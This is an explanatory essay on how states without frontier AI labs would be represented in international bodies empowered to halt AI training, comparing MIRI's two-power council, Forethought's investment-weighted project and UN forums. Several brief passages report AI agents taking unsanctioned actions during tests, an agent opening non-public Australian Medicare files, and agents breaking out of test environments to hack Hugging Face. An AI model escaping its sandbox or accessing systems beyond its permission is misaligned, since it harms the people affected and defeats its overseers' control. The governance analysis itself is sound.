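# How states without frontier AI would be represented in bodies that decide AI training halts

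## What a deciding body would do, and which states lie outside the frontier

Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process a very large body of data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Companies in the United States and China do almost all of the most advanced training, which makes those two countries the frontier states and every other country a non-frontier state. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would give an official body the power to stop the most advanced training. Its rulings would affect nearly two hundred countries, and governments and scholars disagree about what part the non-frontier states should have in such a body.

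### The halt and the finding that triggers it

A training halt is a binding stop on training AI systems above an agreed size or level of capability. It differs from a voluntary pause, which a company can end when it likes.

Size here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. Thirty thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second but reaching 40 per cent of that speed in practice, would take a little over three months to reach that threshold. An inspector who knows the number of chips and their running time can therefore estimate the size of a training run before anyone knows what the model can do.

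But size is only a stand-in for capability. Governments worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or resist its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Schwab and colleagues explain why a rule might apply to training rather than to use. A model acquires its capabilities in training, every product that runs on the model inherits them, and because one model serves many purposes, no single product reveals them all. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman (2026) reports that Maas doubts states can usefully ban AI techniques, since most have both harmless and harmful uses. Maas would have states regulate capabilities instead. Chesterman himself thinks the main gap in global rules is the lack of red lines for AI that people could neither control nor contain.

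If an agreement requires a halt once AI models reach a certain capability, such as being able to escape their developers' control, somebody has to judge whether they have reached it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. One expert might judge that these events meet the condition, while another might blame the way the testers set up the runs. The trigger finding is the official ruling that the condition for a halt has been met. The deciding body is the council, conference or agency that makes this finding or orders the halt. An agreement could have scientists make the finding and governments order the halt, and it would also have to say who decides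 when training may start again. A state could have a large part in one of these decisions and none in the others.

National law offers few precedents for a deciding body. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the European Union, and found that almost every body there that evaluates AI models lacks the power to act on its findings.

No international body can order a training halt, and the diplomacy of October to early December 2026 did not change that. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*) and to develop it within a year (Berliner Zeitung, *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand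 that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation (Head Topics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The UN's own new bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, are meant to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China on 20 November but gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). On 3 December, six companies that had signed a White House accord accepted deadlines for internal controls and outside auditors (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

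In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The Dutch government published their statement, which Stanciuc (2026) covered in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By late November, according to Gill, 32 states and the Commission had signed a call from Norway and Finland, apparently the same text. But oversight could fall well short of a power to halt training, and we can't infer from either count how the signatories would vote on such a power.

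### Seat, vote, weight and voice

A government that asks for representation in a deciding body may mean any of four things. A seat is membership, with the right to attend, see the papers and speak as one of those responsible for the decision. A vote is a yes or no that counts towards the result. The weight of a vote is its power to change that result. Voice is the chance to influence the members without voting, as an observer or through consultation.

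A state's share of the votes can differ widely from its influence over the outcome. Suppose a body has two large states with 49 votes each and a small state with 2, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Any two members can pass it, so the small state has as much power as either large one. The Banzhaf index measures this power by counting the cases in which a member's votes turn defeat into victory. For the small state there are four cases to check: neither large state is in favour, only the first is, only the second is, or both are. Its votes change the outcome in two of the four, and the same count for each large state also gives two out of four. If the requirement rises to 60 votes, a proposal passes whenever both large states support it and fails otherwise. The small state keeps its seat and its 2 votes but changes the outcome in none of the four cases.

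A negotiation on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 showed the same gap under a different rule, which requires every member of the convention to agree. More than 120 countries took part, and nearly 100 pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The United States, Israel, Russia and other arms producers objected, and the meeting settled for two more years of work on proposals that may turn out to be optional. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) adds that seven countries, all outside the AI frontier, had unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations on a rule book.

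Each state in Geneva formally had the same veto, meaning the power to block a decision alone, but in practice a veto helps whoever prefers things as they are. In a body that decides on training halts, its effect would depend on the starting point. If developers may train until the body stops them, a veto lets training continue. If they need the body's permission to train above the line, even a very small state could use its veto to keep the halt in place.

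Voice is the easiest of the four to grant, but it can come too late to matter. Schwab and colleagues give the example of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Eleven states from outside the Council helped to negotiate it, none of them African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, when the text was already open for signature. States have more voice now than they did, though speeches at the UN General Assembly don't commit anyone to anything. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI there, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

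A seat may not be worth much either. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that developing countries need access to computing power and the means to evaluate models more than they need seats.

### The states outside the frontier

Cai and Guan also warn against treating the Global South, the loose political grouping of developing countries, as a single bloc. The warning applies even more to the non-frontier states, which include countries as different as Japan and Fiji. It helps to sort them by what they hold and how a halt would affect them, though some countries fit more than one description.

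France, Canada and South Korea have near-frontier companies that train their own large general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as boundary cases. By outside estimates, neither the French company Mistral AI nor the Canadian company Cohere had trained a model above the Californian line by 30 July 2026. All three countries have an unusual interest in where an agreement sets its threshold. A low threshold would stop their companies along with the leaders, but under a high one their companies could keep training and catch up while American and Chinese companies were halted.

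The Netherlands and Japan are chokepoint states, which control something that frontier training needs. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other tools and materials for the same factories. The Netherlands also published the September call for oversight. Taiwan has comparable control over chip supply but a much weaker claim to a seat. Cai and Guan name its chip-maker, TSMC, as one of a handful of places that advanced AI chip production relies on. But Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so a deciding body open only to UN members would exclude it. China also claims Taiwan as its own territory, and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

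Some states outside the frontier host large data centres. Malaysia and Singapore already do, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have set out to. A halt could leave expensive machines idle on their territory, and inspectors would need their permission to enter. But their position depends heavily on Washington. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed American licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A day later, Trump told reporters that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Taken literally, that would include the Gulf, though WGCU reports no rule to back the remark.

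Mineral suppliers such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a major source of cobalt and tantalum, are at the other end of the supply chain. The Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the UN Security Council in September that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technologies from elsewhere, The Straits Times reports. Her country's minerals may give it less leverage than expected, because China, a frontier state, is also a large mineral supplier. The mineral dispute that worried Washington in November 2026 was with China, whose suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was about to expire, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

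Most countries mainly use AI systems that others have built. All of Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 per cent of the American total, according to figures cited by Cai and Guan. These countries also have few resources to repair the damage when a system fails or attacks. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams in total, compared with six in low-income countries, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Berliner Zeitung reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants an off-switch as a condition of purchase, so that her government can stop using a system it has bought. Such a switch would work in Barbados but would not stop the training of the next model in California or Beijing.

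### The count of 2024

Arguments about who has a say often cite a 2024 review of which UN member states belonged to seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The review appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. Of the 193 member states, seven were parties to all seven initiatives, 68 to only some, and 118, mostly in the Global South, to none.

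The sample covered only initiatives outside the UN, so it left out a 2021 recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI. Poorer states do take part in those forums. The count was also of membership in efforts that, as Chesterman says of international responses to AI in general, are overwhelmingly non-binding. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, identifies the seven states as the G7, the club of rich industrial democracies. The seven do not include China, and six of them lie outside the AI frontier. By this measure Italy had a fuller part in AI governance than China, which suggests that the count reflects wealth and diplomatic ties better than power over AI.

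Nobody appears to have repeated the count. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) still used the figure of 118 a year later, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, put the number of countries with "no meaningful voice" at over 100. Guterres gave a different measure in November 2026, saying that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue that July had never taken part in a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung. A new count would also have to account for bodies that did not exist in 2024, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose founding treaty 29 countries signed in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The total of 118 has probably fallen, but still no state has a vote on a halt,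 because no body can order one.

### Who would pay

Cai and Guan cite Stanford University figures showing that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. A halt would put part of that money at risk. A country that only uses AI would have to wait longer for better systems, which could still be a serious loss. The Straits Times reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade if conditions are right. If training continued when it should have stopped, a country that only uses AI would suffer the harm along with everyone else and have fewer people to repair it.

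Letting a majority of states halt training in the two leading states would allow them to impose losses that fall most directly on a few companies and their investors. If the decision were left to the two leading states, they could risk everyone else's safety. People who disagree about seats and votes mostly disagree about which of these is worse.

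## The view that the leading AI powers should decide

Some proposals would leave the power to halt training with the United States and China, or with the United States and a few allies. Supporters point out that these governments control almost everything a halt would stop. If the United States and China both refused to comply, a vote by the other 191 members of the United Nations would not shut down any large data centre in either country.

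Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) develop this view into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) as a likely cause of human extinction. They want to postpone it, possibly for decades. They estimate that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China halted, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

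The second argument is that the rules will have to change quickly. As training methods improve, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today could be matched with about 10²² in a little over four years. So a limit that is safe when governments sign the treaty soon becomes too loose, and somebody has to keep lowering it. Some improvements also come without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues therefore want rule changes to require agreement from as few parties as possible.

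Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. Inspectors would see training code, data and chips. Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own plan, and each additional government with access would be another possible source of leaks.

No halt works without the two powers, so they must be in the deciding body, but that doesn't justify excluding everyone else. The estimate of a couple of years implies that a halt needs other countries too, and the MIRI plan relies on monitoring chip-making, which depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The case for leaving these states without a vote therefore has to rest on speed and secrecy.

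### MIRI's two-member Council

Article III of the draft creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, whereas an earlier draft treaty had fifteen seats. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves short-notice inspections, and can appoint and recall the head of the technical body. The technical body tracks chips, monitors training and updates the technical rules day to day.

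The Council can act only by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either power could block any lasting tightening or loosening of the limits. A deadlock would leave the existing limits in place, which is safe if they were strict enough to begin with but dangerous if advances in training methods have made them inadequate.

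The Council may select other parties to join its discussions and see sensitive information for that purpose. They get no vote, and they pay nothing because only Council members fund the regular budget.

Article IV limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations, in a training run. Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the training site, whichever country it is in. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This limit is one hundredth of the threshold in California's law. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have exceeded it, so the ban would affect many companies well behind the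 leaders.

If the technical body finds worrying capabilities while monitoring an approved run, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs. But because each Council member can veto the body's decisions, the draft's wording seems to let the United States and China each cancel a pause on one of their own companies. No other government could do this for a company on its territory.

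### A lab in Brazil

Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement, and a lab in São Paulo wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Training would take just under six days on 500 NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their full speed. The lab would have to use a monitored facility, because the draft agreement forbids clusters of more than sixteen such chips anywhere else.

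The Brazilian government first reports the training run to the technical body and gives that body's staff supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the facility to check that the lab uses only training methods on an approved list. Inspectors from either country can refuse permission or demand changes. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it passes information about the run to the American and Chinese governments.

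Brazil has no vote at any of these points. If it thought a refusal unfair, it could open a dispute, but according to MIRI's *Summary*, a later and shorter account of the draft, the arbitrator may be the Executive Council, meaning the same two governments. Brazil would have some influence elsewhere, because every party sends representatives to the division that decides which AI research to restrict. Any party can also ask for a short-notice inspection in another country, though the Council has to approve it.

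The same run in Texas would need a Chinese inspector's approval, so the draft doesn't single Brazil out. But the American government has a say over the run in São Paulo, while the Brazilian government has none over the run in Texas.

Brazil could leave the agreement after twelve months' notice. Until then, the Council and the technical body could take steps to ensure that it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence, and Brazil would have to cooperate. If Brazil had never joined, the lab would need nobody's approval but would struggle to get chips, because members would apply export controls to chips and chip-making equipment. Washington already has some of this leverage over Brazil through the November licensing rule that Head Topics described. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted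 cyber or military attacks. For parties, the draft presumes that any development that breaks its training limits without the technical body's authorisation is aimed at superintelligence, though a run of 10²³ FLOP would hardly count as that in the ordinary sense.

### Votes in proportion to investment

Another version of this view ties votes to money. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, sets it out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note it labels as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would build AGI, whereas MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. But the project's members would ban frontier training everywhere else, so the project would control when such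 training happened and when it paused. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with a majority. Forethought proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply. China could join later. Forethought doesn't propose China as a founder because it presumes that the United States would refuse, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

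Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The table assumes that every share carries a vote, but companies could buy shares and not vote, which would make the American position even stronger.

| Holder | Share | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Passes or blocks them alone | Can block them alone but not pass them |
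| Eight other founders | 15% in total | Cannot change the result | Any four can block them |
| All other countries and investors | 33% in total | Cannot change the result | Cannot block them if all nine founders agree |

In the last row, the nine founders together hold 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than they need, so all other countries voting together could not stop them.

Forethought's examples of major decisions are which goals developers build into the models, whether to release the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and whether to deploy the models. They don't include stopping a training run. If stopping a run counted as an ordinary decision, the United States alone would decide when the project paused. But leaders of all nine founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, and, if the technology allowed it, the weights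 would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them. A Dutch or Japanese prime minister might therefore be able to stop a run even if their country lacked the votes to do so.

Countries that stayed outside the project but agreed not to train frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. Countries that refused would be shut out of AI-related trade. The lab in São Paulo could probably go ahead without asking anyone, since a run of 10²³ FLOP is far below the frontier. But its government would have almost no say in the project. Forethought reserves 10 per cent of the equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If nearly every country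 qualified, Brazil would receive about 0.16 per cent of the total equity, and a seat on the project's board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment.

Forethought concedes that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the group as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control, because it thinks the most likely alternative is American domination with no outside check. This defence depends on the United States accepting limits it could avoid by going alone. Forethought hopes that shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips would persuade it to accept them.

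### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

A two-power council would need both governments to restrain their own companies and admit each other's inspectors. Their talks so far have been much more modest. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, led by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

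The two leaders returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both sides had confirmed the next round of the officials' dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

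The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three directions for the November talks: common categories of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework in which more countries' voices would be heard. That framework would not give those countries a vote. Neither Bessent's stated expectation nor the Chinese list includes a binding limit on training.

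Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. An incident channel would fit that plan, but it is far from letting Chinese inspectors forbid training runs in the United States.

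### Bound without a vote

The main objection to this view is that most states would have to obey rules and admit inspectors without having a vote. If every UN member joined MIRI's agreement and the Council kept its initial members, 191 states would be in this position. They couldn't vote on changes to the rules either, because amendments need only the Council's consensus. Although the United States and China could veto each other's proposals, together they could raise the training limit a hundredfold, and every other state would have to accept the change or begin the year-long process of leaving.

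Theories of legitimacy disagree about when rules can bind people who had no part in making them. A more practical worry, about safety, is that the two governments on the Council are the ones whose companies would lose most from a halt.

A defender of the two-power Council can point out that most countries would give up little. Few have a lab that wants to train above 10²² FLOP, none would pay towards the regular budget, and all would benefit if the most dangerous training in the United States and China stopped. This is a good argument, but it fails if the two powers agree to loosen the limits.

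One of MIRI's two replies is that the Council can expand. Scher and colleagues expect that it may take in states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, which could help France or the Netherlands but offers little to Barbados. MIRI's later summary is more guarded, describing the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two powers. Expansion would also weaken the argument from speed, because under a consensus rule each new member could block a tighter limit.

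The other reply is that a coalition led by both powers would attract nearly all other states. Scher and colleagues expect governments to join as they come to understand the risks, encouraged by offers of security and access to AI infrastructure, and by the threat of economic sanctions if they refuse. This forecast may well be right, because a country that needs advanced chips would have few other places to get them. But predicting that states would sign doesn't answer the objection, which was about whether they should have a vote. Signing to avoid sanctions is weak evidence of consent. It may also lead to weaker enforcement, since the plan relies on police and intelligence agencies in the member countries to find hidden chips, and a government that joined reluctantly could meet its formal duties without searching very hard.

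## The view that every state should have a vote

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, several governments objected to living under AI rules made by a few countries. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their official statements. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued on 24 September that no country would escape the effects of AI, so it should be governed by rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called a common legal framework for AI "long overdue" on 22 September. Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026) also reports that he wanted faster work on an international AI convention.

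On 23 September, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI in the General Assembly. The same day, the country's foreign minister objected in the Security Council to developing countries being "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the Assembly the next day that "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" on developing and deploying AI. *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules*, in The Standard, reports that Angola's president had asked for an African voice in "strategic decision-making" about AI.

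None of these passages mentions a vote on stopping training. Barbados might be satisfied with a negotiation open to everyone, even if a small council then applied the rules. Türkiye's convention would be a treaty, which each state could join or refuse. South Africa's most concrete demand concerned a different body, the Security Council, where it wants a permanent African seat with the same rights as the existing permanent members, according to Paulsen in *International Relations and Cooperation Minister Calls for UN Reform*. Those rights include a veto, so one African country would have far more power than its neighbours.

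A universal vote would also include governments that dislike the idea of restraint. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, complained that state control of AI gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and Nigeria's vice-president told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

PauseAI (2024), a group that campaigns for a global halt, comes closer to describing a universal body with power over training. It proposes a treaty signed by every UN member and an agency that would have to approve each large training run, but it does not specify how the agency would vote. The proposal is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 states makes many of the important decisions, so it might not give every state a vote on a halt. The simplest way to give every state a vote would be a conference of all 193 UN members,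 with one vote each, in which 97 votes are enough to make the trigger finding.

### Sharing in decisions that affect you

The most common argument for such a conference is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which philosophers call the all-affected principle. Guterres appealed to this idea in July, when he said that most countries "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", according to L'Orient Today. The principle supports a vote for every state only if continued frontier training affects people in every country and governments can speak for their people.

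The claim about effects is usually the weak part of the principle. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what is decided, so we can't use the principle to decide beforehand who should take part. He concluded that everyone who might be affected should be included. That seems absurdly broad for a decision about a local road, but it fits rather well for a decision about AI that might escape human control, because nobody can name a country that would be safe.

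The claim about governments is weaker because many were never freely elected, and a seat for such a government may give its people no say.

A claim to some say in a decision also doesn't establish a claim to an equal say. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. If the stake is survival, each person's is about the same, which suggests counting people instead of states. If the stake is what people would lose from a halt, Americans and Chinese have a larger stake than most. Some democratic theorists prefer a narrower rule, under which the people who must obey a decision should share in making it. That could also favour the two frontier states, since their companies would have to stop training. But MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict chips and training in every other member country,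 so under this rule a lab in São Paulo has as good a claim to representation as one in Texas.

### The files in Australia

An incident in Australia illustrates how a country can be affected by AI without having a say over it. In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI, an American company, opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the prime minister made the breach public on 23 September, the day the Security Council met to discuss AI risk. It describes the target as a government health statistics database.

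The files belonged to the Australian government, but Australians had no part in deciding how OpenAI trained or tested the agent, or what it could reach on the internet. A small state with few security staff would be at least as vulnerable as Australia, a rich country with close ties to Washington.

With a vote, Australia could have argued for stricter conditions on training before June, but it would have been one vote in 193. After June, it could have asked other states to treat the breach as evidence for a halt, but it didn't know about the breach for about three months. A duty on developers to tell the affected government within days would have helped Australia more than a vote. In November, Guterres made a similar call for greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).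 The incident channel that the United States and China agreed in September connects only those two governments.

Compensation is another remedy that needs no vote. Berliner Zeitung reports that at the Barbados summit in November, Mottley said an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Compensation would suit a case like the Australian one, but not the disasters a halt is meant to prevent, because a company could not pay for damage on that scale and there might be nobody left to pay. The argument for a vote is strongest in those cases, where a state needs its say before the training run.

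### Consent to a treaty and consent to a decision

Another argument starts from the legal equality of states. In *2026 Foreign Policy Outlook*, Foreign Minister Lamola of South Africa put "the sovereign equality of all nations" first among the principles his country has sworn to uphold. Because states are equal, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not agreed to it, a rule that governments wrote into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1969. A halt can therefore bind every country only if all of them accept it.

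But agreeing to a treaty is different from voting on what happens under it. By joining the UN, 193 states have agreed to carry out the decisions of the fifteen-member Security Council. They could agree to a two-member AI council in the same way. The law would then treat Brazil as having consented to every limit the United States and China set, though it had voted on none of them.

Supporters of a universal vote can answer that limits on training have to change as methods improve, and that a government which accepted one limit in 2027 has not consented to a limit a hundred times higher in 2031. This is a good reason to let all members vote on changes to the main limits, but a less persuasive reason to let them vote on whether a particular training run has crossed a limit they have already accepted.

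Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose a framework convention that would set out shared principles, including inclusive decision-making, and a process for making the most important choices. A separate protocol would contain the safety obligations. With this structure, every state could vote on the principles and the main limits, while a smaller group applied the protocol day to day.

Requiring consent protects the United States at least as well as it protects Barbados. Ninety-seven states can't bind a government that has refused to join, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". India's foreign minister also claimed that each nation has a right to develop its own models. A government that wants a majority to be able to halt American training has to persuade the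 United States to give up its freedom to refuse, and it can't rely on sovereign equality to do so.

### When a global institution has the right to rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane define a legitimate institution as one that is morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance. People have a reason to comply with such an institution, or at least not to interfere with it, even when they think a particular rule is mistaken.

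Buchanan and Keohane don't think the consent of states is enough. Many governments fail to represent their citizens, and powerful states can make refusal so expensive that a weak state's agreement is hardly voluntary. They don't demand global democracy either, because the social and political conditions for it don't exist. They ask for the continuing consent of democratic states, and add several tests of the institution itself:

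- It must not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- Its conduct must broadly match its own stated goals and procedures.
- It must give outsiders enough reliable information to judge all this, hold it to account and argue for changes to its aims.

A conference of 193 equal members would not automatically meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy. If the United States stayed out and ignored its rulings, the conference would deliver little benefit, and its conduct would soon stop matching its stated purpose. China's absence would be just as damaging in both respects, even though the standard doesn't require the consent of undemocratic states.

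A council of two powers might do better on benefits, since it could stop the most dangerous training, but it would have difficulties with consent and information. Democracies such as Japan or Brazil might join under the threat of losing access to chips, and Buchanan and Keohane distrust consent given under that kind of pressure. If only two governments saw the evidence from training runs, nobody else could tell whether they were applying the limits honestly. Wider access to the evidence, with a right to challenge decisions, would answer much of this objection without giving every state an equal vote.

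These criteria support inclusion without requiring one vote per state. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal give more weight to democratic procedure in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024). They object to judging AI governance only by its outcomes, because a system can avoid harm and still deny people their proper part in decisions. On this view, a two-power council would be flawed even if it made every decision correctly.

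Erman and Furendal also distinguish between kinds of authority and kinds of decision. For a halt, the important distinction is between choosing how much risk to accept and finding out whether a model exceeds that level. The choice is political because it involves weighing the chance of catastrophe against the medicines and income that better AI might bring, and experts have no special right to settle that for everyone. Testing what a model can do is mostly technical, and a universal conference could delegate it. Leaving the political choice to two governments is much harder to justify than leaving the testing to a small expert body.

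### The forums that already include everyone

Every member state has some part in two new UN bodies. Azertac reports that the General Assembly created both in August 2025 and held a high-level meeting on AI governance, open to all 193 members, on 25 September.

One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and no more than two could share a nationality. On 13 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

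That vote is a small example of equal voting. The United States, one of the two frontier states, opposed the panel, but it went ahead anyway. The Assembly could do this because a scientific panel needs little from the United States except that it not interfere, but a halt would need American inspectors, courts and police to enforce it.

The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. The panel updates the Assembly on its work up to twice a year, according to a United Nations transcript of one such meeting. It found in its first report that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, according to GDN Online. In September it published an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging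 Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Such evidence could support a trigger finding, but the panel has no authority to make one.

The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The Group of 77 speaks for more than 130 developing countries. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered on 13 January, welcomed the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share lessons. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that the first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and that the panel presented its report there. The United Nations' session note *Bridging AI divides* explains that each thematic discussion was to have two chairs, one from a member state and one from outside government.

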